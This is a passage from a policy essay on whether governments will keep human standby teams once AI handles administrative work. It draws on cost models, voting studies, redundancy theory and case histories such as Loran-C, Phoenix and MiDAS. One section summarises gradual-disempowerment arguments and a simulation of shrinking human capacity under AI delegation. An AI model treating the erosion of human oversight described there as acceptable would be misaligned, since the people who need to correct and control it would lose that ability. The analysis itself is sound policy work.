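where C is its yearly cost, p is the chance in a given year that the AI fails badly enough to need it, L is the loss from such a failure if there is no fallback, and e is the share of that loss the fallback would prevent.

Suppose a national service larger than the benefits agency has a fallback that costs €20 million a year, which might pay for 250 people at €80,000 each. The other figures are also invented, but they show how the answer can change as the AI becomes established.

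| Situation | p | L | e | Yearly benefit | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI is new and the staff are in practice | 10% | €500m | 0.8 | €40m | €20m |
| The AI is more reliable and the staff are out of practice | 2% | €500m | 0.4 | €4m | €20m |
| The same, but the government depends on the AI far more | 2% | €3bn | 0.4 | €24m | €20m |

At first the fallback is worth twice what it costs. Later the AI fails less often and the staff have lost some of their skill, so the fallback is worth only a fifth of what it costs. On those figures, the government should cut the fallback or at least make it much cheaper.

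Changing only L reverses that conclusion in the last row. The loss from a failure could well grow over the years. Former caseworkers retire or move away, so the government can no longer call them back. Other services start to rely on the AI's decisions, and claimants get used to payments within a day and keep less money in reserve. An analyst who updated p and e but kept the original figure for L would recommend cutting a fallback that was worth slightly more than it cost.

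Better AI does not lower every part of p either, because a government can lose access to a model that works well, as happened with Anthropic's. If the yearly chance of losing an AI for political, legal or commercial reasons is 3 percent, p can't fall below about 3 percent however good the AI becomes.

The rule undervalues a fallback in two ways. It uses the average loss, but a government might reasonably pay more than that to avoid a disaster, as households do when they insure their homes. It also ignores what a standby team does in ordinary years, such as noticing that the AI's decisions have got worse. However, a partial cut might make sense, which the rule doesn't consider. A government might get most of the benefit from the first 50 people and very little from the last 50.

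### How little a clean record proves

A long run without failures is the most natural argument for cutting a fallback. It is weaker than it looks. Assume that the AI has the same chance p of failing each year, and that what happens in one year does not affect the next. The chance of ten clean years is then (1 − p)^10. The highest value of p that fits a clean decade at the usual 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

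(1 − p)^10 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Ten failure-free years are therefore compatible with a yearly failure chance of up to 26 percent, or roughly one failure every four years, though they don't show that a chance that high is likely. In the first row of the table, the fallback pays for itself whenever p is above 5 percent. The government would need 59 failure-free years to rule that out, and 149 to rule out a p above 2 percent.

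A clean decade is some evidence that p is low, though. Suppose an official starts out thinking that p is equally likely to be 2 percent or 10 percent. After ten clean years, the official should put about 70 percent on the lower figure, and the average estimate of p falls from 6 percent to about 4.4 percent. With L at €500 million and e at 0.8, the yearly benefit drops from €24 million to just under €18 million, which is slightly less than the fallback costs. A clean record could therefore justify a cut if nothing else had changed, but L would probably have risen after ten years of growing dependence on the AI.

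The agency can easily be overconfident that the AI will stay available because it knows so much about the AI's accuracy. At 10,000 claims a week, it could establish very precisely, from more than half a million decisions a year, that the AI gets 3 claims in 100 wrong. But each year gives it only one observation of whether the whole system failed, so it may still know very little about the chance of losing the AI altogether.

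Pooling experience across agencies lowers the upper limit on p only if their failures are independent. If they are, twenty agencies with ten years each without a failure have 200 agency-years of experience, which would bring the limit down to about 1.5 percent. But if all twenty use the same model, a flaw or a legal order could take it away from all of them on the same day, and they can learn little more about that risk from their combined record than from one agency's.

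The assumption that the chance stays constant is also doubtful. Suppliers often replace their models, so a ten-year record would cover many different systems, and the agency would be using the good performance of retired models to predict how a newly installed one will behave. Testing the new model can fill part of this gap, but it can't show how likely a minister is to ban the model.

### Why budget offices see the cost and not the loss

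The cost of a standby team, mostly salaries, appears in the accounts every year, but the loss it would prevent doesn't appear until a failure happens. Before then, the loss has to be estimated, and the people best placed to estimate it are the managers who want to keep the team. A budget examiner has good reason to doubt their figure, since any agency can describe a disaster that its spending prevents.

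Much of the loss would also fall outside the agency's budget. If the benefits agency could not decide claims for a month, claimants would miss rent payments, landlords would lose income, and charities and local councils would have to help. The agency might spend less than usual that month because it was paying out less. A budget office that looks only at the agency's accounts could miss most of L even after the failure.

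A minister who cuts the fallback will also probably leave office before anything fails. With p at 2 percent, the chance of a four-year term without a failure is 92 percent, and even at 10 percent it is about two in three. Abolishing the fallback, which costs €20 million a year, would save €80 million over the term, and the minister could announce the saving at once. A successor would have to deal with any later failure.

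### Do voters reward preparation?

Ministers might resist these pressures if voters gave them credit for being prepared. The best-known evidence that voters don't comes from US disaster spending. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared each US county's vote for the president's party in the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with total federal disaster spending there over the previous three years. It separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and emergency planning. It also compared each county with itself over time and removed national swings, so that places that always flood, or always vote the same way, would not distort the result.

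Voters rewarded relief spending. A rise from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party. In a separate calculation based on a 1 percent rise in total relief spending, Healy and Malhotra estimated that each extra vote cost roughly $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, although they estimated that $1 of it prevented about $7 of damage in a single four-year election cycle and about $15 over the longer term, a benefit of around 15 times the cost under the break-even rule. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government still spent an average of only $195 million a year on preparedness, against about $3 billion on relief.

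The $15 is an average, and the next project would probably return less, because governments tend to do the most urgent work first. Researchers also can't tell from county figures what individual voters were thinking. Healy and Malhotra considered several explanations and found some support for one of them, that voters like money paid to them personally. Relief that went to individuals won votes, while collective relief, such as clearing debris, did not. Voters may therefore have been responding partly to whether they received a cheque or a public service, and not only to whether the government acted before or after the disaster. This would not help a standby team, which is a public service rather than a payment to individuals.

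A shocking event can make preparation popular for a while. In late 2006, a little over a year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 30 percent of residents named repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of the city's voters called hurricane protection their top concern. Healy and Malhotra took the drop as a sign that interest fades quickly, though the two surveys asked somewhat different questions, so the real fall was probably smaller.

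Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that voters do value prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69 percent would put prevention ahead of relief and 20 percent would put relief first. Majorities favoured prevention even among Trump voters and people with little trust in government. Prevention also remained more popular after respondents had read arguments for relief. The sample was not random, and respondents did not have to pay for the prevention they favoured. But Gilens and colleagues also found that real ballot measures on disaster prevention were as likely to pass as other measures.

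The two studies can both be right. Voters may want prevention but seldom hear about it, whereas relief follows a disaster that is already in the news. Gilens and colleagues suggest this as a reason why prevention wins few votes, and cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief. If so, voters might well support a standby team once they heard about it. But a finance ministry looking for savings has little reason to tell them, and losing a government AI is a much less familiar danger than a flood. The disaster evidence therefore suggests that ministers would get little credit for keeping a fallback unless they made an effort to explain it.

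### Landau's defence of duplication

A standby team also looks like waste in a budget review, because two groups can do the same job and one of them is hardly needed. Landau, an American political scientist, attacked this way of thinking in a 1969 essay, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. He described a plane that landed safely with a faulty rudder because the pilot used other features of the aircraft to compensate. Landau argued that an airliner's extensive duplication makes it reliable and lets it adapt when something unexpected happens.

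Suppose the AI fails one year in 50 and the fallback fails one time in five when called on. If the two failures are independent, the government will lose both only once in 250 years on average. To do as well without a fallback, it would need an AI that failed a fifth as often. *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable yes just add redundancy* (2022), a post on the military procurement blog Acquisition Talk, traces the idea of redundancy to the mathematician John von Neumann, who studied how to build reliable machines out of unreliable parts. The post argues that adding spare parts is usually far cheaper than making every part perfect. It contrasts this with the budgeting system that Robert McNamara introduced at the Pentagon, which set out every weapons project so that officials could find duplicates and replace them with a single best solution.

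Landau also argued that duplication helps people detect errors. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes him as writing that nobody could detect an error in an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts." People find out that one way of doing a job is going wrong by comparing it with another. The blog applies this to the F-35 fighter, arguing that once the Pentagon had committed to a single aircraft for decades, it had nothing to compare it with. In the benefits agency, the standby team provides the comparison, so a budget office that cuts it as a duplicate also makes the AI's errors harder to find.

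Duplication works only to the extent that failures are independent. Caseworkers who read files through AI-written summaries will make some of the AI's mistakes, and will have no summaries to read when it stops. People, unlike aircraft parts, can also change how hard they work. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, objected that earlier work on redundancy took the behaviour of agencies as given, when each may adjust its effort to what the others do. A standby caseworker who knows that the AI is nearly always right might read the file less carefully.

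Landau also gives no figure for how much duplication is enough. Landau and Chisholm later called efficiency "the most pernicious doctrine ever laid on the public administration" in *The Arrogance of Optimism*, but that is little help to an official with a fixed budget. The official still needs something like the break-even rule, and Landau's second argument is a reason to count the errors a standby team finds in ordinary years as part of the team's benefit.

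### Rasmussen's drift towards the edge

A government can also lose a fallback without deciding to cut it. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the Danish safety researcher Rasmussen (1997) described how organisations move towards accidents through everyday attempts to save money and effort. He pictured the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three edges. The organisation runs out of money past the first edge, staff have too much to do past the second, and the work is no longer safe past the third. Managers push away from the first edge and staff push away from the second, and both pushes tend to move the work towards the third.

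Backups make the drift harder to notice. When a system has several defences, the failure of one has no immediate effect because the others still hold, so nobody gets a warning. Rasmussen concluded that under steady cost pressure such defences are likely to "degenerate systematically through time." His main example was the ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. People in ship design, cargo handling, passenger management, scheduling and operations had each made choices that were sensible for their own part of the work, but none of them could see how much of the safety margin the others had already used up.

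Something similar could happen in the benefits agency. The IT department retires the old rules engine, since the standby team can work from paper. The records office stops keeping paper files, since the rules engine can read the electronic ones. The training unit cancels the yearly drill, and the legal department lets the caseworkers' power to sign awards lapse because nobody has used it for years. Each office saves a little and assumes that the rest of the fallback is still there. The agency could then still be paying 100 standby caseworkers but have no working fallback, and its budget would not show the problem.

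Rasmussen drew on industrial accidents, mostly at companies in competitive markets. A benefits agency has no competitors and can't go bankrupt, although a fixed budget and a growing caseload put it under much the same pressure. A more serious weakness is that he worked backwards from disasters, so he found organisations whose defences decayed but missed those that kept their defences in order under the same pressure. His account therefore can't show how common the drift is. A later computer simulation, *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduced the behaviour he described, which supports the logic of his account but adds no observations of real organisations.

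He did think that managers could hold back the drift. A safety campaign pushes the other way, but only for as long as the organisation keeps it up. The same would apply to a standby team that depends on one determined manager, because the pressure to save money will remain after that manager leaves.

### The argument applied to AI

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this reasoning from single organisations to whole societies. They argue that states have served their people fairly well partly because they needed those people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and that AI weakens this need. Governments will want to automate their administration because AI works around the clock, applies policies more consistently and may cost less than staff in the long run. Each step looks reasonable, but together they could leave people with very little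 influence over the state, even if no AI tried to take power.

Their concept of "anticipatory disinvestment" bears most directly on fallback. Once people expect AI to take over a task, employers stop training staff for it and individuals stop learning it, even before the AI can do the job. The benefits agency could then have the money for 100 standby caseworkers and still struggle to fill the posts, because few young officials would choose a career as backup to an AI. It would have to pay more to attract them, which raises C and makes the fallback look like even worse value at the next budget review.

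Kulveit and colleagues argue by reasoning and analogy. They point, for example, to states that live on oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. The Dutch plan already shows the incentive to automate, but the loss of skills and the loss of influence that would follow are predictions. They also expect those who resist automation to lose out to those who don't. This is plausible for companies and armies but less so for a benefits agency, because claimants cannot take their claims to another country's agency.

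*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption matters for fallback because a serious failure along the way could revive support for human capacity, as Hurricane Katrina did for levees, though perhaps for only a couple of years.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, tries to quantify the process in a future where governments rely on AI that is at least as capable as people. Sahoo argues that governments fund responses to visible crises and underfund less visible prevention. As human judgement comes to look slow and expensive, they hand more decisions to AI, and the people who could have questioned those decisions lose the ability to do so.

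In Sahoo's model, human capacity shrinks each year by 8 percent times the share of decisions handed to AI, and by another 9 percent if nobody uses it. A government that delegated everything and never called on its staff would lose 17 percent a year, leaving it with less than half its capacity after four years and about 16 percent after ten. In Sahoo's simulations, the point of no return comes at around 18 years. Ordinary safeguards, such as a public register for contesting AI decisions, delay it to about 25 years, and protected budgets for prevention delay it to about 38.

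These dates are only as reliable as the two loss rates, which Sahoo chose from studies of rather different things. One source for the 8 percent annual rate found that people who relied on AI lost 10 to 15 percent of their skill a month, which would compound to more than 70 percent in a year. Sahoo tries a range of other rates and also reports a comparison with historical data. But the basic equation has no term for hiring or retraining, so capacity can stay level or fall but never grow. The decline is therefore an assumption of the model, and the simulation calculates its speed. A real agency could rebuild its standby team if it had the money, but whether it would get the money is the question in dispute.

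## What happened to fallbacks when earlier technology did the job better?

Once GPS, the US satellite navigation system, was working well, the government shut down its land-based radio navigation network, and the Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to find their position from the stars. The Academy brought back a few hours of lessons after 17 years. The radio network has been off the air for 16 years, and the government has built nothing to replace it, although Congress passed a law in 2018 calling for a backup. These two cases are the closest parallels to AI outperforming government staff, because the new technology had already proved better when the fallbacks were cut.

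Three other cases involved more visible damage but are weaker evidence. Canada and Michigan removed people from the work before their new computer systems had proved reliable. South Korea lost hundreds of online services in a fire because it had never finished its backup.

### Loran-C

Loran-C, which the United States set up in 1957, let ships and aircraft work out their position from radio transmitters on land. A receiver measured the differences in arrival time between pulses from several stations, which showed how much nearer it was to one station than to another. The U.S. Coast Guard's shutdown notice, *Terminate Long Range Aids to Navigation (Loran-C) Signal* (2010), lists 24 stations, 18 in the contiguous states and 6 in Alaska. Because its signals came from the ground, Loran-C would have kept working through most satellite problems that stopped GPS.

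Officials knew early that GPS would be better. In *DOT Should Terminate Further LORAN-C Development and Modernization* (1981), GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, argued that nobody would need Loran-C by the early 1990s and cautioned against investing more in it. GPS reached full operation in April 1995, but Loran-C lasted almost 15 more years, so budget pressure does not always eliminate a fallback quickly.

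For a while the government seemed likely to keep Loran-C as a backup. In December 2004 a presidential directive required the Department of Transportation, working with Homeland Security, to develop and run backups for GPS. According to GAO's *GPS Disruptions* (2013), Homeland Security formally committed in February 2008 to eLoran, an upgraded version of the old network, as the national backup. About a year later, the department requested no money for Loran. Its spokesman called Loran-C "an antiquated navigation system" in Nextgov's *Obama proposes terminating system that backs up GPS* (2009).

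Closing Loran-C saved little money. Its budget was $35 million in 2009, and the Office of Management and Budget's *Terminations, Reductions, and Savings* (2009) projected that closing it would save $36 million in 2010 and $190 million over five years. The 2010 saving was roughly 0.2 percent of that year's listed cuts, which came to about $17 billion. GPS now costs about $2 billion a year to maintain, so the government gave up a possible backup that cost around 2 percent as much as the main system.

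Budget officials justified the cut by arguing that Loran-C would not, "in its current state, serve as a backup to GPS." That was probably true, but only because the government had not finished the upgrade it had promised the year before. An agency could use the same argument against its standby team. It could stop paying for the team's training, point out a few years later that the caseworkers could no longer decide claims, and abolish the team for that reason.

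Congress's October 2009 law allowed the Loran-C shutdown only if the Coast Guard certified that it would not harm maritime safety and Homeland Security certified that GPS did not need the Loran-C infrastructure as a backup. Both did so within about two months. The second condition was a weak safeguard because Homeland Security had already taken the money out of its budget before it had to certify.

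The Coast Guard began shutting down the signal on 8 February 2010 and expected every station to stop transmitting by 1 October. It said in its notice that Homeland Security was still studying whether the country needed a single national backup for GPS, so the government shut down the leading candidate before deciding whether it needed a backup. On 15 October, the president signed another law, which required the department to finish the study.

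### The attempt to replace Loran-C

Three years later, GAO found that the departments had still not met the 2004 directive. Transportation officials thought Homeland Security should provide backups for sectors other than transport, while Homeland Security officials said the directive gave Transportation the lead. Each department's office for the subject had three full-time staff, but one of Homeland Security's three was working elsewhere. Transportation officials told GAO that closing Loran-C had made GPS backups less robust.

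Congress tried several times to reverse course. *LORAN-C Infrastructure & E-LORAN*, the government's legislative history, includes a 2014 law that temporarily stopped the Coast Guard from dismantling the old sites, and one signed in 2016 that let it make agreements with companies to develop a backup. The strongest law was the National Timing Resilience and Security Act of 2018. Under it, the transportation secretary "shall provide for" a land-based backup to GPS's timing signal, which phone networks and banks use to synchronise their systems. But this duty is "subject to the availability of appropriations."

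The RNT Foundation's *DOT must establish a terrestrial backup for GPS* (2026) says that no administration has asked Congress for the money to build a ground-based backup for GPS. The foundation campaigns for such a backup, but other evidence is consistent with this claim. Congress has paid for studies and trials, and in July 2024 the Transportation Department gave nine companies contracts worth $7.2 million in total for field tests.

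Administrations have also tried to repeal the duty itself. GPS World's *$17M proposed for DOT resilient PNT initiatives* describes a budget that requested $17 million to make GPS services more resilient but also asked for the 2018 law to be repealed. The RNT Foundation's *Plus $1.5B for Resilient Military PNT in Space* (2024) reports the same repeal request in four consecutive budget years, and the foundation now believes that every budget since 2018 has included one. Congress has not agreed, and the duty was still in the U.S. Code's *Alternative timing system* in July 2026, although the text no longer included the words "land-based".

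In June 2026, House Energy and Commerce Committee staff wrote in *Subcommittee on Communications and Technology Hearing on June 4, 2026* (2026) that the United States "currently lacks a backup or alternative to GPS." Inside GNSS's *Congress Weighs the State of U.S. PNT* (2026) reports that the witnesses agreed that GPS needs a complement but not on how to provide one. One company would send timing signals from television towers, and another wants the regulator to rearrange a band of radio spectrum that toll collection and home alarms already use. In December 2026, the RNT Foundation's *GPS Backup at Home* (2026) was still urging the Pentagon to make sure someone built a backup.

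### Was closing Loran-C a mistake?

Nobody has shown that closing Loran-C, the older radio navigation system, was a mistake. GPS has had no system-wide outage since 1995, and the US aviation regulator puts its availability at 99.9999 percent. Based on Loran-C's old running costs, closing it has saved more than $500 million. Many users also have other ways to cope if GPS fails. Aircraft can use older radio aids, ships have radar, and Treasury officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that financial firms mainly time their transactions with atomic clocks. Homeland Security officials told GAO in 2013 that the country didn't need a single national backup.

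Local failures are more common. In 2022, jamming of unknown origin closed a runway at Dallas–Fort Worth airport and disrupted about 40 miles of airspace for nearly two days. Lisa Dyer, who heads a GPS industry group, told the House hearing that commercial aviation reported more than 55,000 cases of GPS interference in 2025, up 24 percent in a year, most of them overseas. Loran-C would have helped in Dallas only if the aircraft had carried receivers for it, and few people still used it by 2010.

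A national GPS failure also remains possible. By the method used earlier for a decade without failures, 31 such years are compatible with a yearly failure chance of up to about 9 percent. If the true chance were 1 percent, a backup that prevented half the loss would be worth $36 million a year as long as a long GPS failure cost more than $7.2 billion. GAO thought a long disruption could cost billions, and phone industry representatives told it that mobile service would probably start to fail after 24 hours. The decision was therefore closer than either side made it sound, and upgrading to eLoran would have added to the cost.

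### Celestial navigation at the US Naval Academy

The Navy also had celestial navigation as a human fallback for GPS. An officer uses a sextant to measure the angle between the horizon and the sun or a star, then calculates the ship's position. The method needs no outside signal, so nobody can jam it. Of these cases, this is the most like a standby team, because people have to learn and practise the skill.

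The Naval Academy dropped celestial navigation in stages. *U.S. Navy Midshipmen Returning to the Sextant* (Laursen, 2015) reports that the Academy ended its courses on the subject in 1998. At first, students still learned to use a sextant but entered their readings into a computer instead of doing the mathematics. TheBlaze's *There was a stir when the Naval Academy stopped teaching* (2015), citing a local newspaper, adds that all instruction ended within a few years and that the 2010 curriculum manual didn't mention the subject. Using a computer probably looked like a sensible compromise because it kept the sextant and removed the tedious part, but it also made the backup for one electronic system depend on another.

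The wider Navy removed celestial navigation from its core skills in 2006, according to Ocean Navigator. Keeping it had mainly taken up teaching time that the Academy could use for other subjects. Lieutenant Commander Ryan Rogers, who helped run the Academy's navigation department, explained the decision by saying that "computers are great," but added, "The problem is, there's no backup."

The Navy restored celestial navigation training for navigators on its surface warships in 2011, five years after removing it. The Naval Academy followed in the summer of 2015 with a three-hour programme, on the orders of the head of the Navy. Ocean Navigator attributed the revival to growing worry about breakdowns and cyberattacks. The U.S. Navy gave more ordinary reasons why a ship might lose GPS, such as electrical failures and faulty satellites. Neither decision seems to have been a response to a disaster.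 Michigan Public (2016) reported that investigators had partly blamed electronic navigation problems for at least one Navy ship running aground in the previous decade. A sextant might not have prevented that, because it is mainly used on the open sea.

The Naval Academy could bring the lessons back fairly easily because the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching celestial navigation. One of that academy's instructors, Captain Timothy Tisch, shared his materials, according to Military Times' *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* (2015). An 88-year-old enthusiast told the paper that "the old celestial navigators all passed away," so without the Merchant Marine Academy, the Naval Academy might have struggled to find teachers.

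The Academy brought back three hours of teaching, far less than it had given up. The Los Angeles Times' *In the era of GPS, Naval Academy revives celestial navigation* (2015) called them "brief lessons". The Navy also added the subject to its manual of core skills for officers, which *Navy reinstates celestial navigation course* describes as a way to make the requirement last. That may be optimistic, since the Navy removed celestial navigation from its list of core skills in 2006.

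By the end of 2010, the United States had closed Loran-C and stopped teaching its future naval officers to navigate by the stars. Different organisations gave up these possible substitutes for GPS, starting with the Academy's courses in 1998 and ending with Loran-C in 2010. The Coast Guard said in its notice that a backup for GPS could consist of other radio systems or "operational procedures". Celestial navigation was one such procedure. This resembles the drift that Rasmussen described, in which each office gives up its own safeguard, assuming that others remain.

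### Canada's Phoenix pay system

In 2009, Canada's government set out to centralise pay processing and replace the 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies. Nearly half of those organisations had processed pay for their own employees, and the government moved this work to a pay centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. Both changes were meant to make processing cheaper and more efficient, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018).

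The fallback in this case was the old system and the people who knew how to use it. Pay advisers in each department understood its shifts, allowances and leave, and could often fix mistakes before payday. No one had yet shown that Phoenix, the new software, could work without that knowledge.

The Canadian government moved 34 organisations to the Phoenix pay system on 24 February 2016 and the other 67 on 21 April. According to the House of Commons of Canada, 494,500 pay requests were outstanding by June 2017, about 1.7 per employee. Pay errors came to C$520 million, which is the sum of overpayments and underpayments, not the amount permanently lost.

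Michael Ferguson, then the auditor general, called the project "an incomprehensible failure of project management and project oversight." Canadian HR Reporter's *An ‘incomprehensible failure’* reports that he found Phoenix could not handle some critical tasks when it started, such as requests for retroactive pay, and that the department in charge had known about many of its weaknesses.

When Ferguson later appeared before a parliamentary committee, one member blamed a government culture of letting experts go to save money, and said it was very dangerous to do so before a project had succeeded (openparliament.ca). Ferguson replied that there had really been two projects, centralising the pay advisers and introducing the software, and that the software depended on the centralisation succeeding. There had been many signs that the advisers were not prepared. The government had taken both risks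 at once, so it had few experienced people in the right places when the software failed.

Ten years after launching Phoenix, its federal pay system, Canada is still replacing it with a new system called Dayforce. Phoenix handled C$38 billion in 2024–25 for more than 430,000 current and former public servants. The government planned to run the two systems side by side for several years. In January 2026, despite Phoenix's earlier failure, it shortened the schedule by about three years, partly to avoid the cost and complexity of operating both. Canadian HR Reporter's *From Phoenix to Dayforce* quotes the auditor general's warning that the shorter schedule could create risks like those of Phoenix.

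### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency began using an automated system called MiDAS in late 2013. It checked benefit claims for fraud and could find a claimant guilty without anyone checking the file. Bridge Michigan reported that the system's designers had intended it to work without human oversight. The agency gave up having an official examine each case before accusing somebody.

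By mid-2015, MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. The state reviewed some of them and found that 93 percent were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The Associated Press (2017) specified that this rate applied to decisions the computer made. Sander Levin, a member of Congress from Michigan, said that running a fully automated system this way had broken federal law.

Decisions were wrong less often when staff had taken some part in them, but still often. The agency had about 28,000 of these cases to review. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 and overturned 6,872, or 47.5 percent (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). In 72 percent of the reversals, the agency had originally averaged quarterly wages. If someone earned $6,000 in the first half of a quarter, then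 lost the job and claimed benefits, averaging would show wages of about $460 a week for all 13 weeks, and the person would seem to have been working while claiming. An official who accepted the average would make the same mistake as the computer.

In August 2015 Michigan's unemployment agency stopped using MiDAS to decide fraud cases and gave the decisions back to trained staff. It could do this less than two years after the system started, presumably because it still had people with the right training. Repairing the damage took much longer. In 2017 the agency was still reviewing old cases, and its parent body, the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. In 2022 the state began work on a replacement for the computer system, which Dale (2023), the unemployment agency's director, priced at $78 million.

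MiDAS shows that officials can mistake a bad system for a good one. An agency might cut its caseworkers because it sincerely but wrongly believes that its AI makes fewer errors than they do. MiDAS can't show how a government treats staff once a machine outperforms them, because it was never better than the staff it replaced.

### The South Korean data centre fire

On 26 September 2025, a battery exploded at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, which runs computer systems for much of South Korea's government. The fire destroyed 96 core systems, including the platform civil servants used for their work, and another 551 went offline, according to MLex's *South Korea scrambles to restore core government systems after data-center fire* (2025). By the following Monday the authorities had restored 62 of the 647, The Korea Times' *South Korea faces digital firestorm after data centre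 blaze* reported. They expected to need up to a month to recover the 96 destroyed systems, according to Lee (2025), in *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*.

Officials first discussed a backup centre in 2008. Builders finished it in the city of Gongju in May 2023, but it was still not open when the fire broke out, weeks before its planned opening in October 2025. Asia Business Daily's *Disaster Recovery System Hindered by Budget Constraints... Gongju Center Opening Still Delayed* blames the delay on budget shortages, among other problems.

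Even if the Gongju centre had opened on time, it could have done only part of the job of backing up data and could not have helped Daejeon recover, Asia Business Daily also reported. A copy of the data protects the records, but a service stays down until it has a machine to run on. Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025) reports that only 4.3 percent of the Daejeon systems had a second server ready to take over immediately, which would be about 28 of the 647. Remote data backup covered 352, so an official could have reported that more than half the systems had a backup when few of them could have kept running.

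South Korean President Lee Jae-myung apologised for the disruption and said it was surprising that the government had no better backup after similar outages in 2023. Repeatedly postponing the funding was enough to cause this failure, even without a decision to abolish anything.

### Two patterns

The table compares the five cases. The costs come from official documents, and not every fallback had its own budget line.

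| Case | What took over | Cost of the fallback | Who gave it up, and when | What followed | Rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loran-C | GPS, proven for almost 15 years | $35 million a year | White House and Congress, 2009; Coast Guard, 2010 | No national GPS outage; local interference | None after 16 years |
| Celestial navigation | GPS and other electronics, already better | Teaching time | Naval Academy, 1998; wider Navy, 2006 | No disaster clearly due to the cut | 17 years to restore three hours at the Academy |
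| Canadian pay | Phoenix, unproven | Departments' own pay staff and the old system | Federal government, by 2016 | C$520 million of pay errors by June 2017 | Still replacing Phoenix after 10 years |
| Michigan fraud decisions | MiDAS, unproven | Staff time to check cases | State agency, 2013 | 93 percent of reviewed computer decisions wrong | Under 2 years to return decisions to staff; new system begun in 2022 |
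| South Korean data centre | Central systems already in use | Second site and spare servers, never fully funded | Successive governments, from 2008 | 647 systems offline | Up to a month expected for the worst-hit systems |

Canada and Michigan cut staff before their new systems were proven. The usual advice after such a failure is to test the system properly and keep the staff until it works. That is good advice, but following it would not save the benefits agency's standby team, because an AI that is better than the caseworkers would pass the test. The Dutch plan to cut 25,000 jobs also relies on AI that is not yet proven. If the AI turns out to work well by 2035, the Dutch case will instead be one where the replacement succeeded.

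Loran-C and celestial navigation are cases of that other kind, in which a government gives up a fallback after the new technology has done well. Only these two cases bear directly on AI that outperforms staff. The Academy ended its celestial navigation courses three years after GPS reached full operation, and the Coast Guard began closing Loran-C just under 15 years after. Both fallbacks were gone within the 10 to 20 years that matter for AI. The government gave them up even though both were cheap.

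The lessons and Loran-C had different fates afterwards, and the reason seems to be practical. The head of the Navy could order the lessons to resume, and another college had the materials. Replacing Loran-C required money from Congress, an administration that wanted to spend it, and two departments that agreed on whose job it was. If the benefits agency dismissed its caseworkers, replacing them would probably be more like replacing Loran-C, because it would require a new budget and several years of hiring and training.

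South Korea's government had relied on central computer systems for years, but it postponed a fallback instead of cutting one, so it fits neither pattern neatly. The case matters for AI mainly because a new AI service may never have had a human fallback to cut. An agency that launches such a service with a promise to build a standby team later may postpone the team, as South Korea postponed the Gongju centre.

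There are only two good cases, and they are not really independent, since both come from the United States and involve GPS. If GPS was an unusual technology, perhaps because it was so much better than what came before, both cases would be misleading in the same way.

### Why the known cases are a poor sample

Cases like these become known because something went wrong. Nobody holds an inquiry into a backup that a department closed without harm. Suppose governments cut 100 fallbacks and five of the cuts led to serious harm. Auditors and journalists might write about four of the harmful cuts and only two of the 95 harmless ones. A reader would then see harm in four of the six published cases and conclude that cutting a fallback is very dangerous, when the true rate of harm was 5 percent.

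This problem affects Loran-C and celestial navigation less than it affects Phoenix or MiDAS, since neither cut led to a clear disaster. But both cases are still well known because people campaigned to reverse the cuts. Hardly anyone would remember that Loran-C had been a GPS backup if nobody had wanted one.

Estimating how often governments cut fallbacks, rather than how often the cuts do harm, requires counting the fallbacks they kept, which seldom make the news either. Even if Loran-C and celestial navigation were a random sample, two losses out of two would be compatible with a true rate as low as 22 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence, because 0.22 × 0.22 is about 0.05. But people chose these cases partly because the fallback was lost, so the cases can't establish even that lower bound.

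The true rate of loss could also be higher than these stories suggest, because some fallbacks that nobody has needed yet have decayed unnoticed. Before the fire, an outsider might have counted the Gongju centre as a fallback South Korea had kept, since it had a building and was receiving data.

Budget documents partly avoid this problem, because officials write them before anyone knows how a cut will turn out. The 2009 list of terminations that included Loran-C also included a second engine for the F-35 fighter, then called the Joint Strike Fighter. The Pentagon had paid two contractors to develop separate engines in case one failed. It first proposed cancelling the second engine in the 2007 budget, because the main one was progressing well. The argument against keeping a standby team of human staff is much the same.

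Congress refused to cut the engine and restored its funding every year, including $465 million in 2009. The engine was still on the next year's list of proposed cuts, along with 23 other proposals that Congress had rejected, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *Terminations, Reductions, and Savings in the FY 2011 Budget*. In the same budget round, Congress gave up Loran-C, a $35 million backup, but kept the engine, which cost 13 times as much, so expensive fallbacks are not always the first to go.

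### What a fair sample would need

A researcher would have to start with a list of fallbacks drawn up in a particular year, before anyone knew what would become of them. The terminations list isn't enough, because it leaves out every fallback that nobody proposed to cut and any that was too small for its own entry, such as a few hours of lessons at the Naval Academy. Continuity plans would be a better source, because they cover fallbacks whether or not anyone has proposed cutting them.

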